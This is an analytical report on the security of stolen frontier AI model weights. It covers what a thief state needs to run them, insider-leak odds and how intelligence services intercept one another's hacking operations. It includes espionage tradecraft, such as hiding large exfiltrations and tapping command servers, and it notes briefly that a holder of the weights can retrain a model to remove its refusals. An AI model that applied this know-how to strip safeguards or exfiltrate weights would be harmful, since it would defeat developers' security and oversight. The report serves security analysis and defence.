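# Exposure of stolen frontier model weights inside the thief state's networks

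## What is being asked, and what is known so far?

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training and then uses to turn whatever a user types into an answer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the parameters that "represent a model's knowledge". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access to the answers. Other companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A spy service has no need to steal those, but it might want the closed weights of a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time.

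A state that steals a frontier model's weights has to store the file, run it on specialised hardware and let people work with it, and each of these steps may give other countries' spies an opening. Warnings about such a theft tend to stop at the point where it succeeds and the company that built the model loses its lead. Does stealing the weights make a state more vulnerable to spying than it was before? Is the file easier to take from the state than from the company?

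### What the thief gets

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats the weights as in effect a single computer file. It describes access to that file as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which works through a scenario where a nation-state steals the weights of a powerful American model, borrows more careful wording from researchers at RAND, a US think tank. They argue that the weights deserve special protection because they are the product of costly computing power, data collection and processing, and improvements in method. They add that whoever acquires the weights could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

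The RAND researchers are right to qualify the claim. A thief needs suitable chips and software to run the weights. The weights also don't contain everything the developer's staff learned in making the model, so a thief might run today's model and still not know how to build the next one.

Open-weight models give a good idea of what someone can do with weights alone. Their developers mostly keep back the training code and data, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI. Yet anyone who downloads the weights can run, study, alter and share the model, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The holder of stolen weights could do the same. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many of the limits on what a model will do are in the weights themselves, so the holder can remove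 them. The checks that a company runs on its own servers, such as watching for misuse, would not cover the stolen copy.

Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice that its model has been stolen, and the thief state may not notice if someone later copies the file from it. Nobody can recall a copy once it is made. Bengio and colleagues make that point about published weights, which persist on private machines after hosting sites delete them, and it applies to every new holder of a stolen file.

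Theft in this sense differs from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists stealing the weights from the developer's systems and trying to rebuild the model by querying it as separate security problems. OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, concerns distillation. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI alleged that people it associates with Moonshot used crafted prompts to extract reasoning that its models normally hide. It also confirmed that Moonshot had not hacked its systems, broken encryption or breached a database. Many of the public accusations against Chinese firms are also about distillation, including a warning from three US agencies, covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation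 Attacks* (2026), and a finding in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

A distiller trains its own weights, which it can publish or sell under its own name; Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. A thief, by contrast, holds the developer's exact file and has reason to keep that secret.

### Who might take it again

The developer is the company that trained the model. The thief state used its intelligence service or hired hackers to steal the weights, and now holds a copy. A rival service is another state's intelligence service that tries to get into the thief state's systems. It may work for an enemy or ally of the developer's country, or for the developer's country itself. In that last case, the service would have little use for the weights, since it could approach the developer, but it would badly want to know that they had been stolen.

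Spies have a name for robbing one another's hacking operations. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017), in *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, sort an agency's intelligence by how it came in:

- First-party collection is what the agency gathers itself.
- Second-party collection is what partner agencies share with it.
- Third-party collection comes through organisations that hold or carry a great deal of data, such as telephone companies, social media platforms and advertising networks, whether or not they know that they are helping.
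- Fourth-party collection is the interception of a foreign service's own hacking, for instance by reading the stolen data in transit or by breaking into the servers that receive it.

Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, who worked for the security company Kaspersky Lab, offer these as outsiders' working definitions and acknowledge that insiders may disagree with the details.

Fourth-party collection, in the strict sense, covers only part of the thief state's exposure. Hackers usually direct an intrusion and receive what they steal through command servers, which tend to be outside their home network. A rival that copies the weights in transit is doing fourth-party collection, but one that breaks into the data centre where the thief state stores them at home is doing ordinary first-party collection against a foreign government. The record of services raiding each other's command servers is therefore better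 evidence about exposure in transit than about exposure during the years of storage and use that follow.

### Three ways to lose a secret

A rival service may copy the weights and so gain the capability itself. This is onward leakage, the passage of stolen weights from the thief state to another holder. It is likely to be hard, because the rival has to move a very large file out of a guarded network before anyone stops it.

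A rival may instead learn which of the thief state's ministries query the model, what they ask, and which operations depend on the answers. It could learn this without the weights, from a query log or a talkative staff member. The damage is the kind any government suffers when a foreign intelligence service reads its files.

Or someone may learn that the theft happened. It could be the developer or an onlooker with no spies, such as a journalist, a security firm or a third government. A single document, a defector's account, or a model whose behaviour reveals its origin might be enough. None of these requires access to the network where the weights are held.

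The three events don't always happen together. A rival might copy a file and be unable to tell whose it was. If it does know, it has good reason to keep quiet, because an accusation could alert the thief state to its break-in. An outsider might also prove the theft without access to the weights. Past cases in which the theft of some other technology came to light are therefore evidence about discovery, but only weak evidence about whether anyone could have stolen that technology a second time.

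### Softer than what?

A target is soft if a rival can get what it wants there with little effort, which is different from being attractive. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu suppose that even the best-equipped agency weighs what it stands to gain from a break-in against whether it can get in by reasonable means, such as exploits or credentials it already has. Stolen weights could increase the gain, and so draw more attacks on the thief state, without making its networks any easier to enter.

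"Softer" also needs a baseline. One option is the same state before the theft. That comparison is trivial for onward leakage, since a state without stolen weights cannot lose them, but it is informative for everything else the state wants to protect. New data centres, suppliers and users might open a path to older secrets, and spies who come for the model might find other things on the way. Either would make the state softer, though the theft may make it harder if the state tightens its networks to guard the model.

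The other comparison is between the thief state and the developer, which both hold the same weights. The developer does not set a high standard of security. Bengio and colleagues write that some developers commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Companies also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, and by assumption at least one intelligence service has already stolen this developer's weights. Still, the developer may have improved its defences since the theft, and a rival with good access to one holder may have none to the other.

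Even if the weights are harder to steal from the thief state than from the developer, the second copy can leave them more exposed than before. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance of stealing them from the developer in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of stealing them from the thief state. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 per cent. These figures are invented, and real attempts are unlikely to be independent. But a second copy cannot lower the overall chance of theft as long as the rival's chance of stealing from the developer stays the same.

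### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's attempts to steal technology. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that they asked for more resources to protect AI companies.

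Around the end of September 2026, Reuters reported that few cases of weight theft were known (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the agency's own machine translation into French). Alper names no cases, but a handful of unproven or minor ones would fit both her wording and that of Bengio and colleagues.

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington responded immediately. The fact that Khanna had to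 ask by letter suggests that Congress gets no routine account of such attempts. The companies' answers would be an obvious place to look for a first confirmed case.

The nearest thing to a case since then involves a hosting company and, at least in part, ordinary criminals. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, was broken into twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered the first breach on 6 October and traced it to a financially motivated group. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. On 24 October intruders got in again through an outside cloud provider and reached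 Fireworks' development machines. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses, while Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks itself also lists model weights.

If Inc. Russia is right, someone did access weights of some kind. But Fireworks gives developers access to open models, so the most likely loss is customers' own adapted versions of models that anyone can download. None of these accounts mentions a frontier developer's closed weights or a state behind the attack. Greig also describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to run models at another company's expense, without taking the weights.

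The absence of any recorded theft of frontier weights is weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may miss the copying, or may notice it and stay silent for commercial reasons, and a rival intelligence service that finds the weights in a foreign network protects its own access by staying silent. Without a known first theft, there can also be no known case of the weights being stolen again from the thief. The evidence has to come from related subjects: what it takes to run large models, what intelligence services have stolen from one another, how earlier thefts of strategic technology came to light, and how well researchers can recognise a copied model.

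The American sources are mostly about China, though Khanna also asked about other hostile actors. The thief could be any state, even a friendly one, whose hackers are good enough to steal from a frontier developer. Its circumstances would matter more than which state it is, because a state with its own chips and large data centres would have to let in fewer outsiders than one that must import or rent them. The question is therefore how much easier it becomes for others to copy frontier weights, watch their use or find out about the theft if a state has stolen the weights and means to use them.

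## What must a state build, and whom must it let in, to use stolen weights?

Two servers can run a model with a trillion parameters, and a small team can keep them going. How much more hardware, staff and connections a state needs depends mainly on what it wants the model for. Some uses may require large clusters of chips, a big technical staff or a wide circle of users, all of which a rival service could attack.

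### Fitting the file into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory of its accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do the calculations. The size of the file therefore sets the minimum hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits (one byte) each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least 13 of them. Manufacturers usually put eight in a server, so in practice the thief needs two servers.

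The remaining 280 gigabytes are for working memory. While a model answers, the software stores intermediate results for all the text in the conversation, and these take up more space as the text gets longer and the number of users grows. For example, eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, could just about hold the 8-bit weights of Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, but the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 chips as the smallest workable number. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, for a later version with 4-bit weights, gives eight.

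Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a good stand-in for stolen frontier weights because of its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them divided among 896 "experts", of which only 16 work on any one token (a word or piece of a word). This design reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. At 4 bits per parameter, the file should be 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Spheron puts it at 1.56, presumably because some of the weights use more than 4 bits. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, reports that the model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With the earlier B200, it needs at least 16 chips.

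Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, so a stolen model might be larger than any of these. But even a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would need only 125 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 16 servers, which a government could put in a single room.

The state also doesn't need the newest chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a 284-billion-parameter model on one server with four older AMD accelerators. After fixing faulty output, the engineers got about 89 tokens a second for one user and a combined 1,327 for 64 users. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates the speed limits for a 671-billion-parameter model on 16 H20s, a chip Nvidia made less powerful for the Chinese market. Export controls can make a large service slow and expensive, but they are unlikely to keep a state from running one copy.

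### Serving many people

Running a model can take fewer accelerator chips than the hundreds reported for large services. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek served DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, to the public. The company used separate groups of machines for "prefilling", in which the model processes the user's text, and "decoding", in which it generates the answer token by token. The smallest prefilling unit had 32 accelerators and the smallest decoding unit had 320, for a total of 352 on 44 servers.

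Yet *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports tests of the same model on a single server with eight H200s. The two figures are compatible because DeepSeek's minimum was for an online service that had to answer quickly and handle heavy traffic at low cost. Each accelerator in its decoding group held just one expert from each layer of the model, so that every expert could process requests from many users at once. This arrangement is efficient for serving a large public but has no benefit for a dozen analysts.

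DeepSeek later shrank its decoding group to 144 accelerators, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which also plans for DeepSeek's models on Huawei's own hardware. Each accelerator produced 1,850 tokens a second on average, or roughly 266,000 a second for the group. The prefilling and decoding groups each need a full set of weights, so even one unit containing both keeps at least two copies in memory.

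Kimi K3 shows the same gap in 2026. A user's report on Moonshot AI's download page for the model describes running it on two servers with eight H200s each. The model took 13 minutes to start. It produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request and a combined 147 a second for 54 simultaneous requests, or about 110 words a second at the usual rate of four tokens to three words. The working memory had room for about 309,000 tokens in total, less than a third of the longest text Kimi K3 can take in at once.

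One day after Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3, the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 rented H100s for a total of $64 an hour. It had answers 11 minutes after starting the software. At that price, a year's use costs about $560,000, which is little for an intelligence service. But Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Spheron, and the setup guide in vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for several servers to handle "real production traffic".

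As a rough calculation, suppose a government gives the model to 10,000 officials and one in ten has a request running at a busy moment. At 54 requests for each pair of servers, those 1,000 requests would need 19 pairs, with 304 accelerators and 19 copies of the weights. Better software would reduce all of these numbers, since the user's total output was still rising at 54 requests, but nearly all of the hardware in this example is needed because of the number of users.

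Renting accelerators, which made Hyperstack's run easy, is a poor option for a thief because the weights would be on someone else's machines, perhaps in a country whose intelligence service can compel the owner to help. A state without enough accelerators would have to buy them, and foreign suppliers and maintenance staff might then learn where the accelerators are and what they are for.

### What the file leaves out

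RAND (2024), in its study of how to protect weights, names only two things a thief needs besides the file: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of the calculations that use the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and it says a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

A thief could infer much of the model's design from the weights, which come in large tables whose dimensions reveal the number of layers and experts. But some design choices don't affect those dimensions, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two. DeepSeek changed the function that scores which experts should handle a token from a sigmoid to the square root of a softplus. Neither function contains learned numbers, so the tables would have the same shape with either. In the first few layers, a fixed hash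 function assigns each token to its experts, and a file of weights need not include that function. An engineer without DeepSeek's description could try several common scoring functions and see which gave sensible text, but a custom hash function would be harder to guess.

The thief also needs the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens that the model works with. With the wrong numbering, the model would produce nonsense. The thief needs the conversation format too, in which special tokens mark where the user's words begin, where the model's reasoning ends and where it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Most developers describe this format in a template. For Kimi K3, Moonshot instead wrote a program that builds the token sequence directly, and vLLM's engineers had to reproduce its behaviour in their own software. The thief also has to supply the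 tools, which are separate programs.

Software for running models is freely available, but a new model design can require a lot of extra work. For Kimi K3, vLLM's engineers redesigned how their program stores intermediate results and wrote new code for individual steps of the calculation. They started before the weights were public and built on some fast code that Moonshot released. A thief state cannot ask the developer for help, so if the stolen model has an unusual design and the thief did not also steal the software for running it, its engineers have to do this work alone.

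Even users who have the developer's permission make mistakes when running a model. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot calls publishing a model "only half the battle", with the other half being to make it run correctly elsewhere. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match the near-perfect tool use of an earlier Kimi model on Moonshot's own service, and ends up recommending versions of the model with corrected conversation templates. The programmer Simon Willison complains that open-weight models tend to come as opaque weights with loose instructions for a single platform, and that tool use is especially easy to break.

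These faults are hard for a thief to detect because the model still answers, only less well. Moonshot publishes its own test scores so that others can check their copies against them. A thief state could also put the same questions to its copy and to the developer's paid service and compare the answers, but this would mean sending test questions to the company it stole from.

All this is probably a modest barrier. RAND notes that the architecture is easier to steal than the weights, because it is far less information and more of the developer's staff need to know it. The same should hold for the tokenizer and the software. An intelligence service that can get terabytes out of a company can probably get these too, unless it reached only a storage system that held nothing but weights. Knowledge of how to train the next model is harder to steal, because some of it is in the heads of the staff.

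The state needs engineers who can divide a model among many chips and write code for those chips, and researchers who can tell whether the output is right and can retrain the model. It also needs administrators for the servers, storage and network. Most such people work in companies and universities, and a spy service may have few of its own. One user put Kimi K3 on two servers, apparently working alone with public software and instructions. A reasonable guess for a stolen model with less documentation is a few dozen people. Even a group this small matters to a rival, because several of its members must have access to the weights file.

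The software needed to run the weights gives a rival another way into the network. vLLM's first release for Kimi K3 depended on several unfinished components. Someone has to carry each component and every later fix into a closed network, and a rival could tamper with a component before it arrives. The thief state can inspect the code, but that takes more specialists.

### What two lawful installations needed

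The two closest lawful equivalents to a thief state's installation are American. In each, the model's developer or a close partner helped a government run the model on a closed network.

*Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) describes a system for US intelligence agencies based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, worked on it for 18 months, which included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, who led the work, said his team was unsure how to do it when they began in 2022. The finished system had no connection to the internet and ran on a special network that only the US government could reach. Microsoft also kept the model static, so that it could read files but not learn from them. Chappell worried that a model that learned from users' questions might later reveal them to someone else.

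Although Microsoft's system was isolated, about 10,000 people would in theory have access to it, according to Chappell. It was already answering questions when Microsoft announced it in May 2024, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

The second case went faster, taking about seven months from agreement to classified use. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in January 2025 to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Keating (2026), who visited the laboratory for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, writes that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. By the end of August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)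 had announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado on a classified network.

Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, far more than the arithmetic above requires. But it also runs simulations of nuclear weapons, so the model presumably uses only part of the machine. The laboratory shares Venado with two others, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Decoder reported at the time of the agreement that about 15,000 scientists at the three laboratories planned to use the models. The scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

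Moving Venado to the classified network cut off some research projects that had been using it. Vox gives this as a main reason for the laboratory's plan to install two more supercomputers. Demand was also stronger than the managers had expected. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

A thief state would have no help from OpenAI or Microsoft, and it may have to work out how to run the model without documents. But it could skip a lengthy accreditation and learn from the open-source software that has appeared since Microsoft began. Neither American case gives a reliable estimate of how long a thief would need. The cases do show that a government can give thousands of its own people access to a model on a network closed to the internet, and that once people have the model they want more of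 it. A thief state that starts with a small circle of users may come under the same pressure to widen it.

### A cell, a laboratory or a whole government

The state's exposure depends on how it uses the weights. The figures in this table are rough estimates based on the deployments above, and a real programme could fall outside them.

| Use | Accelerators | People | Network connections | Copies of the weights |
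|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hacking cell | 16 to 32 for a few users | A few dozen | None while it looks for flaws in software; a path to the internet if the model directs attacks | One in use and a backup |
| AI research programme | Hundreds or thousands | 100 to 1,000 | Links between computing clusters and stores of code and data | Many, including altered versions |
| Deployment across ministries or firms | Hundreds or more | Thousands of users, with dozens or hundreds of operators | Links to every office that uses it | At least one for each group of servers |

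A hacking cell can keep almost everything in one room, which makes it a very small target. Its members might carry in copies of the software they want to break into, let the model search for flaws, and take the results back out. They lose some of this advantage if they want the model to run intrusions itself, because it then needs a connection to the outside. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". Two servers that together produce 147 tokens a second will not support hundreds of automated hackers at once, so an ambitious cell would soon need a larger installation.

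Staff in a research programme might retrain the stolen model for new tasks, study how it works or use its answers to train other models. RAND points out that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, and that a developer can put the file behind an interface that returns answers but makes the weights hard to copy. Researchers who alter the model are more likely to need the file itself. The state also has to guard the retrained versions they create, which may be as valuable as the original and could still contain evidence of where they came from.

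If the state gives the model to ministries or firms, most users see only its answers. They cannot copy the weights from a chat window, but they could pass the answers to a rival for distillation or reveal how their office uses the model. Some may not know the model is stolen, because the state can give it a domestic name. The operators probably know more, and there are more of them than in a cell because there are more servers to run. Firms add further risk because they have foreign customers, outside contractors and staff whom the state did not choose.

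The Los Alamos and Microsoft systems resemble this third use, though their networks are closed and their users already had security clearances. A thief state could copy that arrangement, but it would have to exclude any firm or ministry that cannot meet the same conditions. Whether it can accept air gaps and small staffs depends on what it would give up by using them.

### The odds that one person talks

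A simple formula turns the number of people into a risk. Let *p* be the chance that any one person works for a rival service, willingly or under pressure, and *n* the number of people with access. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody is compromised is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one compromised person is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Dean (2025) suggests a value for *p* in *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals the weights of a leading American model. He first assumes that 0.5 per cent of the important staff at the leading American company are compromised. By his account, this is roughly the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project, about five among its 1,000 most important people. In his forecast, the rate peaks at 1 per cent in 2026, and the rates for China are slightly lower. The table adds a lower value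 for a state that watches its people more closely.

| People with access | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At Dean's starting rate, a cell of 50 has a fair chance of staying free of informants, while a research programme of 1,000 almost certainly has one. His staff figures suggest how large a real programme might be. He estimates that in 2024 the leading American company had about 1,000 privileged staff and the leading Chinese one about 200. He expects both companies to grow and then cut their privileged staff to between 100 and 300 through 2027, as they worry more about spies and AI does more of the research.

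In these figures, "privileged" people are those with authorised access to a good part of a company's most useful recent research secrets, and Dean's compromised staff are those who leak such secrets. He separately assumes that about 1,000 employees at leading American companies could work with the weights in late 2024. But a thief state that merely runs a finished model does not need a research staff of that size.

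The value of *p* is a guess. The Manhattan Project was a wartime programme in a fairly open society, and several of its spies acted out of sympathy with the Soviet Union, then an American ally. A modern police state might guard its secrets better, or its officials might be easier to bribe. The historical count also omits any spies who were never identified.

The cases are not independent either. If one recruit brings in friends, informants come in clusters, and the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate. Recruiters also don't choose people at random. A rival that knows who administers the servers will concentrate on them, and cutting the staff from 200 to 50 may just let it devote four times as much effort to each. The formula makes an informant nearly certain among the 10,000 users of a government chat service, but most of them would know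 too little to be worth recruiting.

The thief state's risk of exposure also grows over time, because *n* should include everyone who has ever had access. If a cell has 50 posts and ten change hands each year, 100 people will have known about the model after five years. At 0.5 per cent per person, the chance of at least one informant will have risen from 22 to 39 per cent.

Finally, an informant can reveal the theft without copying the weights. Dean compares a kilobyte of research secrets, which an employee could memorise, with about two terabytes of weights, which nobody could. The fact that the state stole a model is even easier to remember, so an engineer who knows the model's origin can disclose it in one conversation.

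## What have spy services taken from one another's operations?

Stolen weights usually travel from the developer's network to the thief state through command servers in other countries. Hackers rent or break into these servers because sending the file straight home would expose them. Other spy services know this, and some watch those servers or the cables between them for data to take. No public account describes a rival taking a file as large as a frontier model this way, but services have taken much else from one another's operations.

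### Two ways to rob a spy

Guerrero-Saade and Raiu first describe an ordinary hacking campaign. Malware on a victim's computer gathers files, sends them to a command server and picks up new instructions there. The hackers log in to the server to collect the files and leave the next instructions.

In passive fourth-party collection, a rival service copies the stolen files in transit. It needs access to their route, through a tap on a cable, control of a router, or the help of an internet provider or the company that rents out the hackers' server. The files cross at least two stretches of network, from the victim to the server and from the server to the hackers. Careful hackers put more servers in between so that police who seize one can't easily trace the rest. In Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's example, the malware sends everything to Server-P, which has only the address of Server-Q, which has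 only the address of Server-R. But each extra hop adds another stretch of cable, perhaps in another country, where a service with many taps may be copying traffic.

The rival then has to get past any encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and hacks foreign networks, had a team for this. The NSA's slides on the team's work, *TRANSGRESSION Overview for Pod58* (2010), list the methods it encountered. Some hackers used the standard encryption that protects websites and remote logins, while others used old ciphers or simple masking, sometimes in layers. One group used a fixed key. Another took its key from each message's header, so anyone who intercepted the message and knew the format could read it.

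Guerrero-Saade and Raiu point out that even strong encryption depends on how securely the hackers store the keys. The keys are probably on an automated system, and in bad cases on a server facing the internet. A rival that cannot break the cipher may instead break into the machine that holds the key.

Breaking into a server is active collection. Once inside, a patient service works out what the server is for, since it may hold stolen files, only pass them along, or store tools for the next attack. The service then secures a way back in, for instance by replacing the program that handles remote logins with an altered copy. If the server is valuable enough, the service installs an implant that sends the service a copy of everything that arrives on the server.

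The implant can also copy the hackers' tools, hide beacons in the stolen files, and record what the hackers do when they log in. When a hacker opens one of these files on an office computer, the beacon reports back to the rival, giving it a lead into the hackers' own network.

Command servers make good targets partly because their owners neglect them. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu write that hackers are often as careless about their own systems as their victims are, and that skill at breaking in does not carry over to defence. A successful group also has many servers to run, and its government tends to demand more operations without providing more resources. Sheridan (2017), in *Nation-State Attackers Steal, Copy Each Other's Tools*, adds that active collection depends on such mistakes and carries a higher risk of detection.

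*Fourth Party Opportunities*, an NSA slide deck, describes two further methods the agency had. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* published the deck in January 2015, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied the agency's files and gave them to journalists. In "victim stealing", the NSA uses a weakness in another service's implant to take over or share the infected computer. In "re-purposing", it captures foreign implants or exploits and builds its own tools from them.

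Ars Technica describes a case of victim stealing in which the NSA took over a network of infected computers, many of them belonging to Chinese and Vietnamese dissidents. The agency fed the computers false address information so that they accepted an NSA machine as their command server, then gathered data from them and installed its own malware.

A rival that took over the thief's implant in the developer's network could copy the weights directly, without entering the thief state's networks. Such a theft would be a failure of the developer's security, though the thief's implant would have given the rival access. A valuable machine can attract several services at once. Kaspersky found one in the Middle East with implants from six advanced hacking groups.

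Parsons's *NSA Summaries*, an annotated list of the leaked documents, adds that the agency kept up active exploitation only until passive collection was enough. The preference makes sense because passive collection leaves nothing on the hackers' machines for the hackers or security companies to find. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu admit that they cannot observe it.

### A terabyte on the move

A file of frontier weights is much larger than most of what hackers steal. Kimi K3, the open-weight model used above as a stand-in, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Transferring that much data takes 35 hours at 100 megabits a second, or three and a half hours at one gigabit a second. Hackers who risk moving only 20 gigabytes a day need 78 days.

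In slides on Chinese hacking, the NSA (2015) counted at least 500 significant intrusions into US Defense Department systems. Parsons reports that an estimated 50 terabytes were stolen. If both figures cover the same intrusions, the average theft was 100 gigabytes, and stealing one model like Kimi K3 would mean moving about 16 times as much data. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu list stealing large volumes of data among the common mistakes avoided by the makers of ProjectSauron, an unusually careful spying tool.

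The hackers can hide what the file is by encrypting the weights inside the developer's network with a public key and keeping the matching private key on a machine in their own country. An intruder on any of the relays then cannot read the file. A service capable of stealing a frontier developer's weights should be able to do this, regardless of what the groups in the NSA's slides were doing in 2010.

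Encryption does not make the file smaller, and ordinary compression helps only a little. Storing the weights at 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 would halve the size with some loss of quality, but the hackers would have to convert them on the developer's machines, where someone might notice.

A rival that records only which addresses exchanged data, how much, and when can still see that something large moved from one rented server to the next. This is weak evidence by itself, because backups and films are large too. It is much more useful if the developer finds out when its weights left, because investigators can then look for transfers of the same size at that time. A rival with no ties to the developer wouldn't know when the weights left, unless it had its own source there.

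The hackers could split the file across many routes. A rival on one route would get only a fragment that it could not run, and no single transfer would look odd. But the hackers would need more servers, and a rival may already be on one of them.

A state with its own cable taps can collect stolen data without logging in to a command server. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* quotes *Der Spiegel* on how the NSA did this. The agency sent the data towards an uninvolved party's computer, a "scapegoat target", and copied it from the cable before it arrived.

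Guerrero-Saade and Raiu suspect that ProjectSauron's operators also collected stolen files by intercepting them in transit. The malware was set to email the files through a server in Chile that belonged to a large US corporation. When the researchers checked the server, it was well secured and refused mail of this kind. They reasoned that either someone had tampered with it earlier or the attackers were reading the fibre link. They warn that unlucky timing may explain what they found. For stolen weights, intercepting the file in transit would hide the thief's address, but the file would still cross a network where other services may have taps.

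A rival that controls a relay might also change the file. One common format for weights can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so a tampered copy could infect the machines in the thief state's data centre. The thief can prevent this fairly easily by using a format that holds only numbers, and by computing a checksum inside the developer's network to compare with the file that arrives.

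None of this matters if an insider at the developer carries the weights out on a drive and it travels by diplomatic bag, because the thief then needs no relays. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos in briefcases.

To intercept the file in transit, a rival service must already be inside the hackers' servers, or tapping a cable that will carry the file, before the transfer starts. The risk of interception therefore depends on how often spy services get into each other's operations and how long they stay.

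### American taps on Chinese and Korean hackers

In July 2009, NSA analysts found the address of a command server while studying malicious files aimed at Defense Department users. According to an article the NSA (2011) wrote for its own staff, its hackers then got lasting access to the server, which belonged to a series of intrusions it called BYZANTINE RAPTOR. The server carried the instructions and results of a Chinese operation against the United Nations, and occasionally documents that the Chinese had stolen from the UN's network. The NSA copied all of this, and its UN analysts wrote three intelligence reports from the documents.

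The access produced only three reports, but it still worked when the article appeared in April 2011, 21 months after the discovery. If the agency got in soon after finding the address, even hackers moving only 20 gigabytes a day could have sent a file the size of Kimi K3 through that server about eight times while the agency had access.

Another operation went beyond the servers and targeted BYZANTINE CANDOR, a Chinese group that had stolen more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors. According to Parsons' summary of slides from June 2010, the NSA used data from something called ARROWECLIPSE to find and break into a series of the group's machines. It attributed one machine to the Chinese military and believed that the machine belonged to the team leader. The agency learned of future targets and obtained data on victims, source code, new tools and enough personal information to profile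 the probable leader.

Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* quotes the scholar Ben Buchanan, who says the list of targets included biographies of senior White House officials. Buchanan argues that the NSA's intrusion had defensive value because the agency could prepare US networks for attacks that had not yet happened.

Parsons thinks ARROWECLIPSE was an unknown party that had hacked the Chinese group first. *NSA's TAO Division Codewords*, a glossary of the agency's codenames, lists it as the NSA's own operation. If Parsons is right, the Chinese hackers had at least two foreign services on their machines.

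BYZANTINE CANDOR is the more worrying of the two cases for a thief state. The team that steals the weights probably knows whose they are and where it delivered them, and its computers may hold notes, passwords or messages about the theft. A rival that breaks into those computers may also be able to reach the weights, depending on whether the team's network connects to the one where the model runs.

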